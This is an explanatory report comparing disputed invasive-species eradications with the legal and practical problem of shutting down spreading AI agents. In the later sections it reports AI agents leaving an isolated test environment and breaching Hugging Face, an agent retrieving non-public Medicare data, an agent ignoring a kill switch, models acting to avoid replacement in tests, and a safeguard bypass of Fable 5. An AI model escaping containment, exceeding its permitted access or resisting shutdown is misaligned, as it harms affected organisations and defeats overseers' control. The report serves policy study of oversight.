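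The evidence that eradication was unnecessary is stronger, because the federal department eventually agreed after defending the programme for years. If the moth does little damage, California lost little by failing to eradicate it, even if eradication was still possible in 2008. The objectors stopped a programme of little value, but partly for reasons unrelated to whether it would work. Many residents were mainly worried about their health, and the courts had not needed to decide whether eradication would succeed.

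### Foxes in Tasmania

In Tasmania, people disputed whether there were any foxes at all. Foxes do great damage to native wildlife and farming on the Australian mainland, but they do not appear to be firmly established in Tasmania. Reported sightings increased from the 1990s, people found carcasses, and some alleged that someone had deliberately brought foxes in. PestSmart's *Fox eradication in Tasmania* estimates that an established population could cost more than A$20 million a year and endanger more than 70 native species.

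The state's eradication programme lasted about 13 years. Estimates of its cost range from A$30 million to A$60 million, and SBS's *Government outfoxed by faeces, says MP* reports that the programme never found a live fox.

Much of the evidence for foxes came from scats (droppings) that had tested positive for fox DNA. At a hearing of the Parliament of Tasmania (2009), farmers' representatives reasoned that the scats were either genuine or part of a conspiracy. They found a conspiracy hard to believe, so they accepted that there were foxes, overlooking the possibility of honest mistakes. That year Simon Fearn, a scientist in the responsible department, wrote a report listing anomalies in the collection. The Examiner's *Fox collection flawed* reported that five scats had tested positive although they did not come from foxes.

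Even a low error rate can produce a lot of false evidence if a laboratory tests many samples. A hypothetical laboratory that tested 10,000 scats and wrongly reported fox DNA in one of every 200 would report 50 positive scats even if there were no foxes.

The Examiner's *No conclusive fox evidence* reported that seven scientists later spent two years reviewing the programme and found "serious deficiencies in the data and analysis". One of them, the fox ecologist Clive Marks, thought it highly improbable that one or two people could have collected so many of the positive scats. Random laboratory errors would explain that pattern only if those people had also submitted most of the samples. Ivan Dean, a member of the state parliament, alleged a hoax and suggested that staff might have wanted to keep the programme going. The New Daily's *Tasmania’s multi-million-dollar fox hunt ‘likely based on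 hoax’* (2016) reported that police said no criminal charges could be laid, and that the wildlife biologist Nick Mooney was sceptical of the hoax theory.

The absence of foxes since then does not settle the dispute. Stock & Land's *The great fox fable* reported that when the programme ended, the minister responsible said there had been no evidence of foxes since July 2011. One would expect this whether the programme had killed the last few foxes, they had died out unaided, or there had never been any.

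Starting the programme may have been reasonable despite the doubts. At A$20 million a year, foxes would cost A$600 million over 30 years, ignoring discounting. A programme costing A$50 million would be worthwhile if it had at least a one-in-twelve chance of preventing that loss. If foxes were present, waiting to find a live one could also have let the population grow too large to remove.

Running the programme for so long without an independent check of the scats is much harder to defend. In 2007, while the fox hunt was under way, the rabbit eradication on Macquarie Island still lacked funding, although nobody doubted that the island had rabbits. A successful challenge to the fox programme in 2009, the year of Fearn's report, might have saved several years of spending.

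### Four outcomes of a challenge

A challenge that interrupts an eradication can end a real chance of success, delay the work without ending that chance, stop a hopeless or harmful programme, or lead to a better method. One dispute can have several of these outcomes.

| Outcome | Likely examples | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a real window | Grey squirrels in Piedmont | Nobody had shown that eradication was achievable in 1997 |
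| Delays without closing the window | Rats on Lord Howe Island | Native species suffered for longer |
| Stops a hopeless or harmful programme | The apple moth; Florida's 125-foot felling rule | Canker spread while felling was suspended |
| Leads to a better method | Pike in Lake Davis | Lowering the water level may have helped more than the talks |

The grey squirrel case is the best example of a challenge that delayed eradication until it was too late. It is harder to tell whether Florida's later injunctions and the seizure of olive trees in Lecce had the same effect, because both diseases may already have been too widespread to eradicate.

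Delays without a challenge also differ in whether they end the chance of eradication. Eradication was still possible on Macquarie Island after the argument over money, whereas the lack of an approved treatment for coqui frogs probably helped to make it impossible on the island of Hawaii. Opponents can also make a method worse, as they may have done on Lord Howe by insisting on closed bait stations.

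### What an authority could know at the time

A judge or minister has to decide before the outcome is known, but some useful evidence is usually available. An agency can find out how fast a population is spreading by counting repeatedly in the same places with the same number of traps. If inspectors keep finding the species far outside the known range, it has probably been there longer than anyone thought. The judge or minister can then compare the expected length of the dispute with the doubling time.

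A method's record is also easy to check. The managers on Macquarie Island could cite the earlier success on Campbell Island, but if Carey and Harder's count was right, California's officials had no example of anyone eradicating a moth species with sterile males.

A pest's record in other countries can show how much harm to expect. Harder and a nursery owner, both affected by the quarantine, went to New Zealand, where the apple moth was established, and concluded that growers could manage it. California's agriculture department rejected their report, partly because New Zealand's native plants had natural resistance. The objection was fair, but the department could have tested it by measuring damage in the Californian counties where the moth already lived. The agency in Tasmania could also have checked the laboratory's accuracy by sending it unlabelled scats from other animals to see how often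 it wrongly reported a fox.

People with no stake in the programme should do some of this checking. Carey and colleagues say that several members of the apple moth working group received research grants from the programme. Carey and colleagues also recommend that every programme have fixed review dates and criteria for stopping. An agency could also state at the start the largest infestation it could eradicate. If a lawsuit then stopped the work, anyone could check whether the infestation had passed that size before the interruption or during it.

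The authority will often still be unsure, and will have to compare the risks of pausing with those of carrying on. Let *p* be the chance that a pause ends a real opportunity to eradicate the pest, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *q* be the chance that a review stops a programme that should not go ahead, and *C* the cost and harm avoided. A pause is worthwhile if *qC* is greater than *pL*. Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* is 10 per cent, *L* is $300 million, *q* is 50 per cent and *C* is $100 million. The pause then costs $30 million on average and saves $50 million. If the pest population is growing fast, *p* rises with every month of waiting, so a short review may be worthwhile when a long one is not.

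An authority can also lower *p* by continuing the less disputed work during the pause. In California, quarantines and ground treatments went on after aerial spraying stopped. Pluess and colleagues found that nearly 90 per cent of campaigns against the smaller infestations succeeded when authorities banned the movement of possibly infested material or equipment.

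## Who can order spreading AI agents to be shut down

Nobody in Hawaii was clearly responsible for dealing with the coqui frog while it was still rare. Responsibility could be similarly unclear if AI programs began to copy themselves between computers. A spreading AI agent is an AI system that acts with tools over many steps and whose running copies multiply on computers its developer does not control. A shutdown order is a binding decision by a company, court or government that somebody must stop those copies. Who can give the order, and who can carry it out, depends mainly on where the copies run.

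In the best-known AI incidents of 2026, agents made by OpenAI acted outside their permitted scope and got into other organisations' computers. The agents did not spread, and the models ran under OpenAI's control, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. The incidents still show how long it took to recognise the problem and tell the people affected.

### Three places where copies can run

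To run an AI model, a computer needs the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. If every copy runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can stop them all without anyone's permission. To force a shutdown, a government needs legal power over only that company. The main risk is that the developer doesn't notice the problem, though the off switch can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a "kill switch" and stopped only after someone intervened manually.

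Copies may also run on machines rented from a cloud company. The customer can shut them down, and so can the cloud company, whose contract normally allows it to suspend customers who break the law or its rules. The developer cannot, but if the parameters were stolen, it could ask a court for an injunction, which would speed up the removal instead of delaying it. Police could also obtain a warrant. But cloud companies do not routinely inspect what their customers run, and a copy might move to a competitor's machines before the first company acted.

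The third situation involves an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone with suitable hardware run it. The developer can take down the download page but cannot switch off copies that people already have. Only the owner of each machine, or an authority with jurisdiction over that owner, can stop them. Running a published model is generally legal, so an authority would need a new law or evidence of a crime to stop an owner who agreed to run one. If an agent had installed itself on a machine without permission, police could probably treat it as malicious software.

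| Where the copies run | Who can stop them directly | Who could order it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's computers | The developer | An authority with power over the developer | Noticing the problem |
| Rented cloud machines | The customer or the cloud company | A court with jurisdiction over either | Finding copies before they move |
| Private machines in many countries | Each owner | Courts and police in each country | Nobody can reach all the copies |

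A spreading agent could be in all three places at once. The developer might then stop its own copies within minutes without much reducing the total number.

### From the first alert to the last copy

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, with some safeguards switched off. The agents left that environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report on the incident.

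| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace unusual activity to a test but advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected software offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
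| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises a further alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely attackers, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

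OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, and 23 days from the alert of 27 June, to identify its own agents. It owned the models and ran the tests, so a lack of legal power cannot explain the delay. The staff on call in June knew that agents in a test were behaving unexpectedly, but misjudged how serious this was. The leaders in charge of incident response did not learn how much the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. But stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out were working on later tests.

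The shutdown took another nine days after OpenAI identified the agents. The last version found had few users, and OpenAI does not link it to the attack. The company had overlooked this version even though it owned the computers and had every legal right to stop its models. The last few goats on Raoul Island were also the hardest to find. A cloud company looking for copies among thousands of customers' machines would have a harder task than OpenAI did.

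Outside researchers checked part of this account. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices with a contractor from Redwood Research, a similar group. They worked there for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. The count leaves out the activity of May and June because OpenAI chose those July dates as the scope of the incident.

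### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it retrieved data that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In November, the Australian government published almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the incident, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the timeline.

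The portal went offline 88 days after the breach. For the first 54 days, apparently nobody knew about it. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs, but told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. Services Australia, which runs the portal, then took five days to read the email, confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.

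OpenAI had sent its email on 10 September to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until 19 September. Services Australia had rated the impact as low and was concentrating on the repair, which may explain why it didn't tell them sooner. It is unclear what the institute could have done, since the agent was in the United States and had presumably finished its task months before.

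The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. Politicians who wait for proof of harm before they pay for an eradication take a similar risk. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written to the agency.

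Such delays can become much shorter. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and had informed the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours. Searching old records instead can be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

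The delays of 2026 suggest what could happen if agents were spreading, although no population grew because of them. The doubling times in this table are invented, because nobody knows how fast the number of copies of such an agent would double.

| Delay in 2026 | Growth if copies double every 30 days | Growth if copies double every week |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack to identification, 9 days | 1.2-fold | 2.4-fold |
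| Alert of 27 June to identification, 23 days | 1.7-fold | 10-fold |
| Medicare breach to notification, 83 days | 7-fold | 3,700-fold |

Real growth would slow as suitable computers became scarce. More copies would also leave more traces, so somebody might notice them sooner than OpenAI noticed a single agent in June. But a delay that is harmless at a slow growth rate could make removal hopeless at a faster one, and an authority would have to act before it knew the rate.

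### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The European Union has the clearest public power to stop an AI model. The European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

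The European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. A provider that refuses risks a fine. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Unlike the EU's regulation on invasive species, the article sets no deadline for any of these steps.

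So far the Commission has mainly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

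In early November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the authority with the strongest powers was still trying to count the incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that campaigners and researchers then urged European leaders to use the full range of powers, including removal from the market.

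It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A judge might have to decide the question, which resembles the one in the illegal hunting charge over the squirrels at Racconigi, where the charge depended on whether the work counted as research.

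Recalling an open-weight model would achieve little, because the provider could only stop offering it and ask users to delete their copies. National police and courts would have to deal with anyone who refused, under whatever laws they had.

### Reporting duties and export controls in the United States

No American statute gives a federal agency a general power to shut down a dangerous AI model. Two states require companies to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Both states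 can seek penalties from a company that fails to report, but neither law lets an official order a shutdown.

A reporting deadline can shorten only the part of the delay that follows discovery. If California's 15-day deadline had run from 12 August, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have heard almost four weeks earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. The breach might not have been reportable in California, where loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. California also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

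The fastest shutdown of 2026 came from the US Commerce Department, which used a law meant for another purpose. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that it did so the same evening.

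The department had used export controls, which require companies to get a licence before supplying certain goods or technology to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented and reports that the government later allowed certain trusted partners access. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

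Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing the models' safeguards. The case did not involve spreading agents, but it suggests that a government can have a model switched off within hours if it knows which company to write to and the company obeys.

The legal basis is less certain, and the government did not publish its order. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority, because it lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the authority plausible but the facts unclear. A Harvard Law Review blog essay questions whether access to a model counts as an export, partly because the department's export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a "release". The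 department would find it harder to use such a law against an agent with no connection to weapons. Export controls also generally exclude published software, so they would be of little use against an open-weight model.

### Bills for a federal shutdown power

Several proposals in Congress would create a more direct power to order shutdowns. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to stop their systems. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

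The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably not have applied to that attack. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and the attack mostly involved an unreleased model. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began in a test. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, so the exclusion is sensible when a test goes as planned, but it makes less sense once the agents have left the test. The duty to keep an off switch would also be hard to apply to an open-weight model.

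Anthropic has been lobbying for a different procedure that would require a judge's approval. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, such as loss of control over an agent. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model's release, and no other department could order a halt. According to Tom's Hardware, the power would apply only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. A judge could correct a mistaken decision, but the procedure might be too slow if the number of copies doubles every few days. Halting a release also would not stop copies already running elsewhere.

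None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats were rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more incident reporting, and that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

### What police can do about malicious software

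Police have already removed unwanted programs from computers whose owners did not know the programs were there. In early 2021 hackers broke into many Microsoft Exchange email servers and left programs that let them return. Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, but many owners did not find or remove the hackers' programs. On 9 April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete the programs remotely. Four days later the Justice Department announced that the FBI had cleared hundreds of servers in the United States and was trying to notify their owners.

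Since 2016, federal rules have allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI did not need a separate warrant for each place. Florida's courts had been stricter about warrants for inspecting gardens. The FBI deleted only one kind of program and did not repair the weakness that had let the hackers in. Somebody could have broken into an unrepaired server again, much as grey squirrels can return to a wood that trappers have cleared.

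In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a spying program called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. French authorities and the security company Sekoia had found a command that made the program delete itself. The FBI first tested the command to check that it would not damage anything else. It needed nine warrants. It got the first in August 2024, and the last expired in early January 2025. The warrants covered only computers in the United States, so other countries had to decide under their own laws whether to do the same.

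These removals worked because investigators could recognise the program, reach the machines and get it to delete itself. An AI agent might have no built-in command for self-deletion, and its copies might have different file names or use different versions of a model. But an agent would be harder to hide than PlugX. A powerful model takes up a lot of storage and needs expensive chips to run at a useful speed, so far fewer machines could host it, and their owners would be more likely to notice the load.

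Conficker, a self-copying program that infected several million Windows computers from late 2008, shows that copies can survive for years without such an operation. Security companies and internet registries blocked the addresses from which its makers could send it instructions, and the makers eventually abandoned it, but the program stayed on people's machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured the cleanup in 62 countries by tracking infected machines' attempts to fetch instructions, and found that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

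Several governments had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the study found no visible effect from them. Conficker seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers. Owners had little reason to act, because most of them probably did not notice the infection and the abandoned program did them little obvious harm.

Suppose the number of infected machines had fallen from eight million, an invented starting figure, to one million in those six years, halving every two years. If owners removed copies of a spreading agent no faster than that, and the copies would otherwise double in less than two years, their number would keep growing. The authorities would then need something closer to the FBI's operations in every country where copies were running.

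## Whether a shutdown of AI agents would be contested and delayed

People have already contested the withdrawal of AI systems through public protests, lawsuits and negotiations with governments. These disputes show who might object to a shutdown order and how quickly. None of those systems was spreading from computer to computer, so the disputes don't show how much harm a delay would do, which depends on how fast the agents copy themselves.

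### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Many users complained that they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some thought of it as a friend or partner. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, saying only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. It did so on 13 February, despite new protests and petitions.

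The protests postponed GPT-4o's retirement by six months, which probably made it easier. Unlike squirrels, which multiply during a delay, GPT-4o could not spread, and its users gradually moved to newer models. The delay may still have harmed some people. Critics thought the model flattered its users too much, and several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with the model contributed to suicides.

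The users had no legal power over OpenAI, but the company wanted to keep them as customers. Users' loyalty to an agent would matter less once it was running on computers its developer did not control, because the developer could no longer choose whether to shut it down.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its model Claude Fable 5, which had been available for three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

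Anthropic did not think this justified a recall. When it repeated the test, every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result. The government's reasons are harder to assess because the letter gave no details. According to S&P Global, the head of the department's export bureau said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department.

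Anthropic was in the best position to sue, but it complied and negotiated. On the day of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Over the next two and a half weeks, it trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

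Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June, 11 days after the order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's models. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the order had cut off Legion's software developers in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not win back the ground it was losing to competitors. It also claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asks what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

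A company that has lost a tool it pays for can show a court a more conventional injury than the people in Maryland who sued because they liked watching swans. Legion could also attack the order's breadth. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. Florida's agriculture department had made a similar mistake with its county-wide search warrants.

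Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, eight days after Legion sued. Anthropic and the commerce secretary both attributed its return to their work together, so the lawsuit probably did little to shorten the suspension.

Others objected without suing. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers worried about the government's readiness to intervene. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), critics argued that the suspension had given Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had also affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*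 (2026).

### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

A longer legal dispute began after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he would label the company a supply chain risk and did so on 3 March, according to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

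Anthropic sued on 9 March. The company alleges that the government violated the Constitution by punishing it for its views on AI safety, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported that dozens of researchers at Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google sent the court a letter of support.

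Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts, and the judges disagreed at every stage. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the label during the case. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's 'most powerful' AI model suspended days after debut* explains that this let government departments and military contractors keep using Claude. The appeals court in Washington refused to grant a suspension on 8 April, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

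In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, struck down the label under one law, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September the Washington court upheld it under the other law by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

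The Pentagon case is only indirect evidence about shutdowns, because the Pentagon wanted to end its own use of Claude, not to have Claude switched off everywhere. But about 200 days passed between the lawsuit and the Washington ruling, which shows how long a full hearing can take.

The Washington judges also took seriously Hegseth's warning about models "shutting down unexpectedly and thus causing important military operations to fail". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing certain military tasks, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A customer with that fear may insist on a copy that the developer cannot access, and the developer could not stop such a copy if it began to spread.

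### The welfare of AI systems

Some people might oppose a shutdown for the sake of the AI systems themselves. They could argue that an AI system may have experiences or interests that matter morally, and that nobody should risk harming those interests by ending the system without a good reason. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future. They do not claim that existing systems do, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a system matters morally.

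Someone can accept this argument and still want to stop a spreading agent, because preventing attacks on people is a good reason to do so. Delay would also mean stopping more copies later, much as a late cull kills more animals. That would not persuade someone who believes AI systems have a right not to be stopped, for the same reason that comparing the number of deaths does not settle the dispute over culling animals. But if every running copy has such a right, an agent gains moral protection by copying itself, which is a strange result.

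It is also unclear how much a shutdown destroys. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (parameters) of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express. Its reasons were that some models had acted to avoid replacement in tests with invented scenarios, that users valued particular models, that researchers might want to study old ones, and that the models might have interests of their own.

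A model can run again if its weights are saved, so its retirement need not be permanent. But the weights do not include the notes an agent has written since it started its task. Anyone who thinks an agent's memories matter would want the authorities to save those notes too.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and declare AI systems nonsentient. Such laws make it very unlikely that an agent could sue in its own name. Customers and developers could still sue over their own losses from a shutdown, just as people brought the lawsuit over Maryland's swans.

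### The argument from eradication

The history of eradications suggests an argument that a shutdown could come too late:

1. Authorities can remove every copy of a spreading agent only while there are few copies.
2. Removing them requires a decision that somebody can challenge.
3. A challenge suspends the removal while the copies go on multiplying.
4. The suspension is long compared with the time the copies take to double.

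Even if all four statements are true, they show only that a challenge could delay a shutdown until the AI agent can no longer be eradicated. An infestation can double several times and still be small enough to remove, so the outcome also depends on how close the number of copies was to the limit when the suspension began. How likely a challenge is to prevent eradication depends on where the copies run, who uses them and what the courts do in the meantime.

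### Switching off one company's computers

Squirrels get harder to remove as their numbers grow, but a developer can switch off ten million copies of a model on its own computers about as easily as ten. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours, although it said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. As long as one company controls all the computers, the comparison with eradication doesn't hold, because the copies can never become too numerous to remove.

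The comparison with eradications works better for copies on machines with many owners, because the work increases with the number of owners. If somebody stole a model's weights and ran copies at two cloud companies, two cooperative security teams might remove them all in a day. If the copies had reached a thousand private companies, no single team could do so, and the chance to remove them all would have been lost at some point as they spread.

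Authorities may never have a chance to eradicate a model whose weights have been published. Animals that survive a cull have to find mates and breed before their population recovers, but somebody with a stored copy of a model can restart it in minutes, even if the police have removed every running copy in the world. Eradication in the strict sense, with no expected return, would require finding every stored copy, including those on disconnected disks. Authorities would probably have to settle for control. In that case, a lawsuit that delayed control could still do harm, but it would not be the reason eradication failed.

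The published model might need additional software or instructions to act as a spreading agent. If only a few people had those files, the authorities might still be able to eradicate the agent, even though the model remained available. But somebody else could write similar instructions.

### Who would defend a spreading agent

An AI agent known to be attacking people would have few defenders, so shutting it down would divide the public much less than culling hippos does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, politicians who rarely agree complained that the government had done too little. In Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026), both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, blamed the president's closeness to the technology industry.

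Opposition to a shutdown order becomes more likely if it also stops agents that people find useful, and these may be hard to tell apart from the agents it is meant to stop. Some customers of American banks give an AI agent access to their accounts, for example to analyse their spending. A senior bank official quoted in Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) said that banks struggled to tell whether an agent in an account was acting for the customer or had gone rogue. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America have responded by restricting automated agents in general.

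An authority looking for a spreading agent might likewise order every agent based on a certain model to stop. Companies in Legion's position would then have reason to sue. A narrower order would produce fewer plaintiffs but miss more copies, as a smaller felling radius in Florida would have missed more infected trees. Owners might also demand proof that their own copy was dangerous, as homeowners in Miami did for their trees. If the agent behaves normally until it receives a signal, that proof may not exist yet.

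An AI agent may be running on a machine whose owner never agreed to it. Most such owners would presumably welcome its removal, unless the removal damaged their data. Opposition would therefore come mainly from people who had installed an agent deliberately, and an authority could reduce it by dealing with the unwanted copies separately.

Authorities may be slow to shut down an AI agent even if nobody defends it. In mid-September 2026 Trump told a technology conference that fears about AI were "all a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. He conceded that people had to be careful, but said this did not mean stopping an industry. In November members of his AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI, but the administration had still not announced any requirement to do so. On this evidence, a shutdown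 is more likely to be delayed by a hesitant government that wants the industry to grow than by a campaign to save the agent.

### Emergency orders, courts and borders

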